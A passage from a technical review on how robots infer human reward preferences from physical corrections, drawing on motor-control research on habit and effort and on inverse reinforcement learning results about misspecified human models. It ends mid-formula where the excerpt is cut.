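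One weakness of these simulations is that the cursor no longer matched the force people felt in their wrists. In the third experiment, the experimenters therefore weakened a real muscle. They electrically stimulated a wrist flexor while a weight stretched it, which temporarily reduced its force by an estimated 15% to 72% without affecting its sense organs. A model that minimized the sum of squared muscle activations predicted that activity in the damaged muscle would rise to 1.17 times its earlier level, but it rose to 1.80 times. Scaling up each person's old pattern accounted for 87% of the variation in how muscle activity changed, while the effort-minimizing model accounted for 6%.

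The fourth experiment tested whether people had failed to adopt the better patterns because they could not produce them. It used patterns that people produce naturally. Five participants held their palms down while the cursor responded as if their palms were up. All five stayed closer to their palm-down pattern than to the palm-up pattern that would have suited the cursor. Sensory feedback from the arm's actual position might have made the palm-up pattern harder to produce. De Rugy and colleagues reply that a brain unable to override such feedback could hardly be computing the best muscle pattern.

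Habits like these weaken the case for assuming that the force a person applies to a robot is the one that takes the least effort, since people kept using a muscle that didn't help them. They need not make the robot misjudge the force it receives.

### Familiar patterns can be close to optimal

Minimizing effort predicts muscle activity much better in some familiar tasks. In *Optimization of Muscle Activity for Task-Level Goals Predicts Complex Changes in Limb Forces*, McKay and Ting (2012) studied three cats standing on a platform that slid 5 centimetres in one of 12 directions. They tested each cat with its front and back feet at up to four distances apart. They modelled 31 muscles in each hind leg and calculated how the muscles could produce the forces needed for balance with the lowest squared muscle activation. The model predicted detailed patterns of muscle activity and force under the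 feet.

The predictions improved when the researchers made the model's muscles work in fixed groups, known as muscle synergies, adapted from earlier recordings. Controlling the muscles in groups took about twice the effort of controlling each one separately. The cats' behaviour therefore fitted a low-effort solution, though probably not the lowest-effort one.

These results don't contradict the wrist experiments, because the cats' muscles worked as they always had. De Rugy and colleagues accept that natural muscle patterns can look nearly optimal. They propose that evolution, development and experience have produced patterns good enough for common situations, and that the brain recalls these patterns instead of recalculating them. A model that minimizes effort could then predict movements well in familiar situations but fail in unfamiliar ones, which for most people include pushing a robot.

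Even ordinary pressing does not always fit a minimal-effort model. *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* (Borzelli, Berger and colleagues, 2013) analysed eight people pressing in 32 directions at a fifth of their maximum force. It compared recordings from 17 arm and shoulder muscles with two predictions, one minimizing squared muscle activation and the other minimizing squared activation of synergies. The synergy prediction was more accurate, but it had an advantage because the synergies came from the same recordings. Both predictions had much larger errors than a direct fit of the synergies to the recordings, which suggests that people combine synergies in ways that don't minimize effort.

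Minimizing effort can produce synergies, so their presence alone is not evidence of habit. In *Are muscle synergies useful for neural control?*, De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2013) simulated wrist muscle activity that minimized effort, and it broke down into synergies much as real recordings do. People also seem to avoid the most wasteful patterns. Mulla and Keir describe studies in which each muscle's activity mostly lay towards the lower end of the range that could achieve the task.

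### Drawn towards a practised direction

Use-dependent learning is the tendency for a movement to become more like the movements a person has just made. Diedrichsen and colleagues (2010) isolated it in *Use-dependent and error-based learning of motor behaviors* by using a wide target, so that people did not need to correct errors in their initial direction. Passively guiding people's hands along a path angled 8 degrees from their previous direction was enough to shift their own reaches towards that path.

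In a second experiment, a physical constraint forced people's active reaches into a particular direction. After the experimenters removed it, people briefly veered the opposite way, as if still pushing against the constraint, and then veered in the constraint's direction for longer. A robot that holds firmly to its path might have the same effect on someone whose hand is resting on it. The person could later push along the robot's old path out of habit, and the robot could mistake this for approval of it.

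*The Binding of Learning to Action in Motor Adaptation* points out that use-dependent learning appears readily in directions that don't affect the task, but is much weaker or absent in directions that do. Habit and the minimum intervention principle therefore both concern the directions in which people have little reason to correct their movements.

Verstynen and Sabes (2011) found that frequent reaches in one direction biased reaches to other targets as far as 90 degrees away. According to *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, they proposed that people combine what they see with an expectation from recent trials about where the target will be. On this account, the bias comes from a sensible guess about the goal.

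In *Dissociable use-dependent processes for volitional goal-directed reaching*, Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether the bias arises while people plan a movement or carry it out. One target appeared on 86.8% of trials, and each of six others appeared on 2.2%. In the first experiment, ten people could start moving whenever they liked. In the second, 32 people had to wait half a second after the target appeared, which gave them time to finish planning.

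| Angle between the rare and the frequent target | Average bias, free timing | Average bias after a half-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 7.6° | 3.3° |
| 60° | 19.9° | 3.5° |
| 90° | 28.2° | 2.8° |

The averages in the middle column combine two main kinds of reach. Some set off almost straight for the frequent target and others close to the correct one, with the rest in between. For the target 90 degrees away, the average would be the same if 29% of reaches went towards the frequent target and the others missed the correct one by 3 degrees. The reach directions in Verstynen and Sabes's data also had two peaks. Across both datasets, the bias fell by 6 to 24 degrees for every extra tenth of a second people took to start moving.

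Most of the bias therefore came from starting before the plan was ready. The remaining bias, about 3 degrees, did not depend on the angle between the targets, and rewarding accurate reaches to the frequent target did not change it. Tsay and colleagues attribute this part to carrying out the movement.

The same two-part pattern occurs when people push against something that doesn't move, which is closer to correcting a robot. In Marinovic and colleagues' *Action history influences subsequent movement via two distinct processes* (2017), people moved a cursor by pressing with the forearm. The bias was large when they had 150 milliseconds to prepare and small when they had 500. It also tended to grow over repeated trials, though the increase was clear at only one of six target angles.

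In *The Consistency of Prior Movements Shapes Locomotor Use-Dependent Learning*, more consistent practice at a new way of walking produced a larger bias toward it. Most of that difference faded quickly, but a small aftereffect remained. A robot that repeats the same fault would give people very consistent practice at making the same correction.

Other results make the bias harder to predict. *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals* reports that it disappeared when people moved their hands fast (as distinct from starting to move sooner). A mistaken expectation about the target's location can't explain this. *Sequential effects in reaching reveal efficient coding in motor planning* reports that in an unpredictable setting, people's reaches veered away from the direction of the previous one. A designer who wanted to subtract the effect of earlier pushes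 would therefore need to know whether they bias the next push toward or away from their own direction.

### Curving around an obstacle that has gone

Habit can also affect the shape of a path. In *Hand Path Priming in Manual Obstacle Avoidance*, Jax and Rosenbaum (2007) had people slide a handle across a table while watching a stick figure of their arm on a screen. Targets appeared in a ring 16 centimetres from the centre, sometimes with a virtual obstacle halfway along the direct path. On trials without an obstacle, people curved their reaches more if the previous trial had one.

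The extra curve took time, and the experimenters scored people partly on how fast they finished. The curve also carried over to targets in other directions, so people were not simply repeating the same muscle commands. The effect was strongest when successive targets were close together or nearly opposite each other.

People might have curved their reaches in case another obstacle appeared. To test this, the experimenters repeated a fixed pattern of two trials with an obstacle and two without, and told half of the participants about it. Those participants started moving sooner, so they had used the information, but their paths curved just as much as when the obstacles were random. Jax and Rosenbaum conclude that people reuse their last plan and only partly edit it, because following a slightly longer path takes less effort than working out a new one.

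When obstacles appeared on only a quarter of trials, the bias disappeared after about two trials without an obstacle.

This seems to conflict with Tsay and colleagues' finding that time to prepare removes most of the directional bias. But people who waited half a second with the target in view could finish planning the path in advance, whereas people who knew that no obstacle was coming could not, because they still didn't know where the next target would be.

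### Improving a habit without replacing it

Someone can respond to effort and still end up far from the least effortful solution. Suppose a person usually guides a mug 60 centimetres around the left side of a laptop, when the path around the right side is 50. Any small change to the left-hand path makes it longer or brings the mug too close to the laptop, so a person who improves only by small steps would stay on the left. The left-hand path is a local optimum, better than any similar path, and the right-hand path is the global optimum.

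Ganesh and colleagues (2010) concluded that people's movements depend on memory of earlier movements and on local reductions in error and effort, not on a search for the global optimum. Izawa and colleagues (2008), by contrast, described adapting to a new situation as finding a new optimum. De Rugy and colleagues cite both papers in calling the evidence mixed, since people respond almost optimally to some changes but not to others.

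The two accounts make the same prediction when the new optimum is close to the old habit, because small improvements lead there anyway. They differ when reaching the optimum requires a large change. Bobu and colleagues' method assumes the global version, since the smallest push, u*, may be very different from the person's usual one.

Habitual coordination can interfere even when people are learning to correct an error. In *Implicit motor adaptation patterns in a redundant motor task manipulating a stick with both hands*, people tilted a stick in a regular way as they moved its tip to a target. Disturbances to the tilt caused errors in the direction of the tip, even though people could apparently have ignored those disturbances. A mug that a robot carries can also tilt as it moves, so a person's usual way of combining movement and tilt could affect a correction aimed at only one of them.

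### Habit or slow optimization?

The main objection to the wrist experiments is that two hours is very little compared with a lifetime of using the same muscles, so people may have been optimizing too slowly for the experimenters to see it. De Rugy and colleagues reply that people changed their commands quickly enough to hit the targets, and ask why those people could not have reduced their effort in the same time. One possible answer is that people notice every missed target but can easily overlook wasted effort in one wrist muscle.

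Longer practice does change muscle patterns. Berger and d'Avella (2024), in *Myoelectric control and virtual reality to enhance motor rehabilitation after stroke*, describe "virtual surgeries", in which software rearranges the forces that a person's muscles appear to produce. People at first failed to adapt to rearrangements incompatible with their existing synergies, but improved with more time to explore. *Developing new intermuscular coordination patterns through an electromyographic signal-guided training in the upper extremity* reports that 10 of 12 people could not activate two elbow muscles separately, even when given a tip. Training left those ten people's habitual pattern intact, so people may be able to learn a new pattern while keeping the old one.

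Learning a pattern that a task requires is different from finding one that only saves effort. More time does not always help, either. De Rugy and colleagues cite studies of permanent changes to the nerves or muscles used for walking, in which compensation was slow and incomplete at best.

Several kinds of experiment could separate habit from slow optimization:

- Extend the practice over days or weeks. Slow optimization predicts that wasted effort will keep falling, while a habit could leave it unchanged. The absence of a significant drop in six people over 90 minutes can't rule out a gradual one.
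- Teach people the cheaper solution, then let them choose. If they had only been slow to find it, they should keep it. Zahed and Berniker's report that people return to straight reaches after practising a curved path fits habit better, provided that the curved path really took less effort.
- Give two groups different practice and then the same task. Optimization predicts that the groups will converge, and habit predicts that they will stay apart for as long as the habit lasts.
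- Change the task gradually in one direction and then back again. If people switch to a new posture at a different point on the way back, their choice depends on what they did before as well as on the present task.

This last effect is called hysteresis. Schütz (2025), in *Which factors influence plan reuse in a sequential posture selection task?*, notes that sluggish muscles could in theory cause it, but that several studies trace it to planning. People may still be optimizing in a broader sense, by reusing a plan because making a new one takes effort. Like Koeppen and colleagues' "computational effort", this planning effort would have to be measured independently before anyone could test the idea.

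A consistent error isn't necessarily a habit. *Motor biases reflect a misalignment between visual and proprioceptive reference frames* compares explanations for systematic reaching errors, using data from three decades of experiments. It attributes the errors mainly to a mismatch between where people see a position and where they feel it to be. Someone who always pushes a little to the left may therefore have a stable perceptual error rather than a habit. Changing what the person practised beforehand would help tell the two apart, since a perceptual error should stay much the same.

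### The mug after a run of sideways pushes

Suppose the person has just pushed a robot sideways twenty times because it kept drifting towards the edge of a table. On the next run the robot stays clear of the edge but carries the mug too high. The person wants only to lower the mug and pushes with 20 newtons. Down is 90 degrees from sideways, so Tsay and colleagues' results for the 90-degree target give a rough idea of the possible error.

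The table uses the earlier mug example, in which 20 newtons implied a weight of 2, and assumes the same scale for sideways position. The last column shows Bobu and colleagues' β̂ for a robot without a sideways feature, with λ set to 1 and two force components.

| | Downward force | Sideways force | Inferred weight on height | Inferred weight on sideways position | β̂ without a sideways feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
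| Time to prepare (2.8° bias) | 20 N | 1.0 N | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Hurried push (28.2° bias) | 17.6 N | 9.5 N | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

After the hurried push, a robot with a sideways feature would infer a substantial preference that the person doesn't have, while one without it would probably ignore a genuine correction to the height. Since the 28-degree average comes from a mixture, most real hurried pushes might be close to the intended direction, with a few nearly sideways. A robot that received only one push could therefore do better or much worse than the table suggests.

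A habit of guiding objects in an arc would cause a different error. Suppose a person has been steering the mug around a laptop, and someone takes the laptop away. If the person pushes the mug along the same arc again, Losey and colleagues' rule would shift the weights towards longer paths and any other feature that increased along the arc, even though the arc reflects where the laptop used to be more than what the person wants now.

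People could push back if the robot then moved in a way they disliked. But if the mug's sideways position doesn't matter to them, they may never correct the robot's false preference. Repeated pushes would not remove that preference either, because a bias in a constant direction does not average out.

There is no direct evidence from people correcting robots. The experiments on directional and path bias used reaches or presses towards targets, and a correction may give people more time to prepare. Wang and colleagues' participants watched the robot for about 14 seconds on average before stepping in, so their bias may have been closer to 3 degrees than to 28. Someone who grabs the robot's arm to stop a sudden mistake has much less time to prepare.

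Wang and colleagues' participants each supervised 64 trials in a row, so the recordings could show whether the direction of one correction depends on the previous one. A controlled test would have half the participants correct a sideways fault twenty times and the other half a height fault twenty times, then give everyone the same new fault. If the two groups pushed in different directions, the difference would measure how much of a correction comes from habit.

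## How a wrong model of the person distorts the inferred reward

Bracing, habit, unsteady hands and limited strength make people's pushes differ from the ones a least-effort model predicts. These differences are harmless if they only scale every inferred reward weight by the same factor, but serious if they distort one weight more than another or bias the estimate in the same direction every time.

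### When one direction takes more effort

Suppose a person cares equally about the mug's height and its sideways position, with a weight of 4 on each, but vertical pushes cost them twice as much as sideways ones. They might have a weak shoulder, or have to lift their own arm along with the robot's. If they move the mug by d_h vertically and d_s sideways, their reward is:

4d_h + 4d_s − (2d_h² + d_s²)

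They stop when the added effort of moving slightly further equals the added reward, which is where 4 − 4d_h = 0 and 4 − 2d_s = 0. A robot that assumes both directions are equally effortful, with λ = 1, then applies θ = 2λd to each.

| | Height | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 4 | 4 |
| True cost per squared unit | 2 | 1 |
| Distance the person moves the mug | 1 | 2 |
| Weight the robot infers | 2 | 4 |

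The robot now estimates that height matters half as much as sideways position. Suppose it later finds a path that gains 1 unit of sideways position but loses 1.5 units of height. It estimates that this path is better by 4 − 3 = 1, so it takes the path. For the person, the path is worse by 2, since they gain 4 and lose 6.

Choosing a different λ does not help. With λ = 2, the robot infers weights of 4 and 8, which have the same ratio. Losey and colleagues' simpler update has no effort term, but it produces the same error because effort still influences the person's pushes. If the features change in proportion to the movement, the rule adds α to the weight on height and 2α to the weight on sideways position.

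If the robot replans after each push, the person can reduce the error by correcting the height again. They will do so only if the remaining improvement seems worth another push, and people are likely to stop sooner in the direction that takes more effort.

Bobu and colleagues' β̂ would give no warning here, because no smaller push would have changed both features by the same amounts.

A robot makes a similar error when it ignores a limit on what the person can do. In the earlier mug example, someone with a weight of 3 on height would do best with a push of 30 newtons. If they can only manage 20, a robot that assumes they could have pushed harder infers a weight of 2. Researchers call this choice set misspecification, because the robot is wrong about which options the person had. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites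 work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors can be catastrophic.

### Errors that averaging removes, and one that it doesn't

Suppose a person wants to push straight down, but the direction of each push varies randomly with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. If the errors are independent, the average direction of n pushes has a standard deviation of 20/√n degrees. Now suppose every push also leans 10 degrees to the left, out of habit or because the person misjudges where the mug is, and the robot's model has no term for this lean.

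| Number of corrections | Typical random error in the average | Constant error | Constant error in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 10° | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10° | 10° | 1 |
| 16 | 5° | 10° | 2 |
| 100 | 2° | 10° | 5 |
| 400 | 1° | 10° | 10 |

After 100 corrections, the robot is 95% confident that the intended direction lies within about 4 degrees of its average, but the true direction is 10 degrees away. If the robot has a feature for sideways position, it will give that feature about 18% of the weight it gives to height, although the person doesn't care about sideways position. Further corrections make the robot more certain of this wrong estimate.

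Combining corrections from many people would help if some lean left and others lean right, but not if most of them share a bias, such as one that comes from being right-handed.

A constant bias is also the simplest kind. Wang and colleagues found that people missed and added corrections at different rates depending on how competent the robot was. If a robot improves as it learns, the bias in its data may therefore change, and an adjustment that worked in its first week might not work in its fifth.

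### One number for three kinds of error

In the Boltzmann model, only β can account for a push that differs from the best one. If three people each push down with 20 newtons and sideways with 4, then with λ = 1 and two force components, β̂ is the same for all of them.

| Person | Sideways force over several pushes | Reason | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 N, left or right at random | Unsteady hand | 0.06 |
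| Second | 4 N to the left every time | Habit | 0.06 |
| Third | 4 N to the left every time | Wants the mug away from a laptop that the robot has no feature for | 0.06 |

A low β suits the unsteady person because it makes the robot average over more pushes. It slows the error caused by the habit but doesn't remove it. Cutting β to a quarter doubles the scatter the robot expects, so in the earlier example it would take 64 corrections instead of 16 for the truth to lie two standard errors from the robot's estimate. A low β wrongly describes the person avoiding the laptop, because they pushed exactly as they meant to.

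Some methods deliberately use β as a catch-all. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with human feedback on language models, describes earlier work that fits one global β to account for systematic bias across types of feedback. It also describes work that varies β with the type of feedback or the expertise of the person giving it. Varying β helps if some sources are less reliable than others, but it still cannot represent the direction of a bias.

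The same problem can arise without an effort penalty. In Wang's method, a single number, σ_p, sets how much noise to expect when comparing motions. If people consistently favour one side out of habit, the method can only treat this as a preference or as noise.

Getting the value of β wrong does much less damage than using β to represent a bias. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why for a related model of noisy choice. If the person's β is twice what the robot assumes, the robot infers a reward twice as large, and the best path is the same. This requires the effort penalty λ to scale along with everything else. If the designer fixes λ, as in the one-dimensional mug example, the best-fitting weight stays at 2λd whatever β is, and only the robot's confidence changes.

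### The same behaviour, any reward

The person with the habit and the person avoiding the laptop push in exactly the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of ambiguity is general. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), which specifies what the person does in each situation.

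For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. For example, someone who pushes the mug down may want it low and be good at getting what they want, may want it high and consistently do the opposite of what would help, or may not care about its height and push down by reflex.

More data cannot settle this, because the proof assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a robot does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward consistent with the person's behaviour.

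Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the person must contain enough information to reproduce their policy π, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. "The person does π and wants nothing" adds only a few lines to that program, so it is close to the minimum length. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

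They also argue that the explanation most of us would accept is longer than these degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this conjecture with informal arguments. The results about simplicity depend on a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely.

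The argument about simplicity may also prove too much, because a similar construction works in physics. A law that just lists everything that happens is about as short as the real laws combined with the initial conditions. Physicists have found useful laws anyway, so people evidently judge explanations by more than program length.

The paper reports no experiments, and its formal setting has a finite set of actions and a person who always does the same thing in the same situation. But the one-line proof doesn't depend on what the actions are, so it applies to pushes too. To infer preferences from pushes, a robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which it cannot get from observing behaviour alone. The claim that people minimize effort is one such assumption.

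Motor control experiments can still test a model of the person, because the experimenters tell participants what to achieve. If the participants adopt that goal, the reward is known and the experimenters can infer the planner from their behaviour. A robot can use such findings to interpret the pushes of someone whose goal it doesn't know. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out learning both the reward and the planner from the pushes alone.

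### Which mistakes leave the reward usable

Some ambiguity would remain even if the robot knew the planner exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour would still identify the reward only up to a potential. Suppose the person receives a bonus whenever the mug reaches a certain height and pays it back when the mug leaves that height. Over a whole path with a fixed start and end, the bonuses and repayments cancel. The robot cannot detect them, but it doesn't need to, because they don't affect which path is best.

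Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when the planner is wrong as well. Their analysis relies mainly on the observation that a learning algorithm settles on whichever reward makes its model reproduce the observed behaviour. A wrong model is therefore safe only if the real person behaves as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward.

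What counts as equivalent depends on what the robot has to do. If it only has to find the best behaviour, the Boltzmann model tolerates any error that keeps the best action in each situation the most likely. If it has to rank all possible behaviours correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. A model in which people always choose a best action tolerates no errors by either standard.

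Unequal effort across directions fails even the easier test, which requires the person's most common correction to match the best one under the robot's model. For someone with weights of 4 and 4, the best correction under that model moves the mug 2 units in each direction, but the person's most common correction moves it 1 unit in the first direction and 2 in the second. Noise that grows with force could pass the test, as long as pushes are still most common around the best one.

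This is encouraging about noise, but the theorems may not apply to robots that people push, because they assume finite sets of states and actions, unlimited data, and a model that could have produced the observed behaviour for some reward. For a robot with three features and a fixed λ, there may be no weights that reproduce a person's pattern of pushes, and the theorems do not cover that case.

Errors about time and about how the robot responds are harder to tolerate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all behaviours the same way, to 1. A person's discount rate sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. They find that if the robot is even slightly wrong about this rate, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below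 0.5.

This happens because a deposit's bonus cancels against its repayment only at the right discount rate. If the bonus is 1,000 and the true and assumed rates are 0.99 and 0.98, the repayment is off by 10 at every step. The bonus can be arbitrarily large, so the error can be too. A similar result holds when the robot is wrong about how actions change the world, including what the person expects the arm to do when they push it.

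These worst cases need rewards with huge hidden deposits. A robot with weights on height, tilt and distance from a laptop can't represent most such rewards, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. For corrections, the theorems show that a guarantee is missing, but not how large the error usually is.

Their 2022 paper adds that none of the standard models can guarantee that a learned reward still works when the dynamics change, as they would on a different arm. One possible solution is to observe behaviour in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that, if the environments differ enough from each other, these observations can guarantee that the reward transfers even if it is not fully identified.

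### Small modelling errors and large reward errors

No model of a person will be perfect, so a designer needs to know whether small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward weights. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that they can, and identify conditions under which they won't.

The bad case can be constructed for any model, any set of observed actions and any tolerance. The constructed person differs from the model by less than the tolerance in every situation, but the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. The construction raises the probability of the observed actions, and almost nothing else, for people with the true reward.

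In the mug example, this could be someone who hardly cares about height but likes pushing with a force between 19.999 and 20.001 newtons. The range is so narrow that it barely changes the person's overall behaviour. But if the robot happens to observe a push of exactly 20 newtons, it mistakes this liking for a strong preference about height. The proof requires continuous actions, which pushes are, so in principle it applies here. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, because the odd preference would have to match exactly the pushes the robot observes.

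Their positive result requires strong log-concavity. This means that when the weights move away from the best-fitting ones, the log probability of an observed action falls at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2/c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the real person's behaviour and the model's. Intuitively, a small change in the curve can't move a steep peak far.

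This condition fails if an action becomes less attractive as a weight rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example in a three-by-three maze, where going up is best for low and high values of the weight but not for those in between.

The simple model of pushing satisfies the theorem's condition because its log probability is a parabola in θ. In the unequal-effort example, if the person's movements vary as much as the robot expects, the divergence is β and c is β/8. The theorem therefore limits the squared error to 16, and the actual squared error is (4 − 2)² = 4. The theorem holds, but it allows an error large enough to make the robot choose the wrong path. It is more useful when the model is nearly right. If vertical pushes take 10% more effort than sideways ones, rather than twice as much, the robot infers 3.6 when the true value is 4.

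Hong and colleagues also ran experiments, none of which involved physical corrections. In three grid mazes, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip in an unintended direction, or cared too little about the future. In the video game Lunar Lander, the software had to infer a landing pad's location from the behaviour of simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly. The error in the inferred reward stayed small when the model was close to the simulated person.

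The researchers then collected flights from 10 real people, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways because they did not allow properly for gravity. They trained one policy to imitate all 10 and moved the assumed model towards that policy in steps. The inferred location of the pad became more accurate as the model got closer. This is good evidence that better models help in that game, but the researchers tested only one path from a wrong model to a right one, and the policy imitated the 10 people as a group rather than any one of them.

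The experiments matter more here than the formulas for specific biases. For example, if a person is wrong about how the world responds, the divergence is at most 2|A|R/(1−γ)² times the size of the mistake. Here |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward and γ is the discount rate. In the mazes, which have five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount rate of 0.98, that multiplier is 100,000.

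Skalse and Abate dispute the importance of the positive result, arguing that it assumes a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and that ordinary distance is a poor measure of error. For example, a reward function with tiny values is close to its negative, yet the two rank all behaviours in opposite orders. Using their own measure, they prove that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to small changes in behaviour.

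Someone who very slightly prefers the mug low behaves almost identically to someone who very slightly prefers it high. Their rankings are opposite, so confusing the two people counts as the largest possible error. But neither would mind the mistake much, as long as the robot's choice affected only the mug's height.

Both objections matter less for corrections. When the designer fixes λ and supplies a few features, only one set of weights best fits a push like the one in the example, and the scale of those weights is meaningful. So for robots that learn from pushes, catastrophic errors from tiny flaws in the model seem less worrying than ordinary errors from large flaws. The flaws can be large, as the hidden effort of a tense arm shows.

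### When a departure from rationality helps

A noisy person can be easier to learn from than a rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show this with people who choose between two options. Suppose one person values A 1 unit more than B, and another values it 3 units more. If both are perfectly rational, they always choose A, so their choices don't distinguish them. If they instead follow the noisy Boltzmann model with β = 1, they choose A 73% and 95% of the time, and enough choices reveal how strongly each prefers it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases of this kind the noisy person's behaviour reveals the reward completely, while the rational person's reveals nothing.

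They tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random decision problems with simulated people, using software that inferred the reward knowing exactly how each person was irrational. With enough data, seven of the eight had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did. The exception was an exaggerated response to losses compared with gains.

They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards. Some drivers planned further ahead than others.

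| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss (lower is better) | Similarity of inferred and true weights (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.35 |

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the software gives to the true reward. Guessing at random among four rewards gives a log loss of 1.39, so the software learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead. That driver merged between two cars regardless of how much they valued speed. The short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, so their driving revealed their preference.

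Effort has a similar effect on pushes. If moving the mug took no effort, a person would put it exactly where they wanted it, however much they cared. Because pushing takes effort, a person with a weak preference stops sooner, so the robot can tell a weak preference from a strong one. In the unequal-effort example, a robot that knew how much effort the pushes really took would recover the weights of 4 and 4 exactly.

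That benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues' software assumed that systematically biased people followed the Boltzmann model, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. It often did much better when given the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. The same holds in the mug example. A robot that assumes vertical pushes take 1.5 times as much effort as sideways ones infers a weight of 3 on height, which halves the error. Any assumed ratio between 1 and 3 gives a better estimate than assuming equal effort.

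For the person who leans 10 degrees, a robot that learns from 25 or more corrections has a higher expected log loss than one that considers every direction equally likely. By this measure, its beliefs are worse than the ones it started with, but log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily. The robot's best guess is still only about 10 degrees off, far better than a random direction. Its overconfidence does harm if it stops the robot from asking for help or changing its mind.

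Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, partly because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward to check the inferred reward against. Their simulated people also never changed. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work that models people's mistakes to infer their rewards assumes that their behaviour is fixed over time. That paper instead studies a person who is still learning.

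People who correct a robot are often still learning how to do it. Suppose practice reduces the cost of vertical pushes from 2 to 1.5. The person now moves the mug down by 1.33 units instead of 1, and a robot whose cost estimate was exactly right before the practice would wrongly infer that the weight on height had risen from 4 to 5.3.

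## Inference methods that rely less on minimal effort

A designer who does not trust the assumed effort of a push can have the robot measure that effort for each person, use only part of the information in a push, or learn from something other than force. The methods below are ordered roughly by how much they assume about the person, starting with the most.

### Measuring the cost of effort

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, use a person's recorded movements to infer how the person weighs error against effort. They assume the person is an optimal feedback controller with signal-dependent noise, and look for the weights that make those movements most probable.

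The main difficulty is that a researcher can see where the hand went but not where the person thought it was. The software therefore keeps a running estimate of where the person thought it was. At each moment it calculates which command the person would choose, how much noise a command of that size would add, and therefore how probable the next recorded position is.

In the main test, the software had to recover three cost weights from 100 simulated reaches: one for effort and one each for the hand's speed and acceleration at the end. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027. It rose to 1.766 when the software left out the noise that grows with the command, and was still 0.702 when the researchers replaced this noise with constant noise of the right average size. The last comparison is the relevant one for robots, because a well-chosen β in the Boltzmann model also matches the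 average scatter without capturing how scatter depends on force.

Schultheis and colleagues also fitted the model to a monkey's reaches, and simulations with the fitted weights looked much like the real movements. Since nobody knows the monkey's true costs, the match shows only that the model can reproduce the data.

They took the size of the noise as known. Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022) estimate it together with the cost weights in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, though so far only in simulation. They also show that signal-dependent noise changes the average movement as well as the scatter around it. In the earlier example, the person whose force scatters by a fifth aimed for about 7% less force than the Boltzmann model predicts. A robot given the size of the scatter could correct for this by raising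 its estimate of the person's weight by 8%.

This approach drops the fixed effort penalty and the constant scatter but still assumes that people act optimally. A habit would show up in the results as an odd cost, and muscle tension that adds no net force would not show up at all. Neither team studied people correcting a robot. A robot could fit a person's costs in a practice task with a stated goal and then use them to interpret later pushes, but the costs that Berniker and colleagues fitted predicted people's forces poorly once the task changed.

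### Corrections that belong together

Sometimes a person has to make one thing worse to improve another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves an arm towards the right place but squeezes or stretches the bag, and the second push moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that treats each push as independent evidence will infer from the first push that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

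Li and colleagues score the whole sequence instead:

D = Σ αᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξₜ, θ) − γ Σ ‖aₜ‖²

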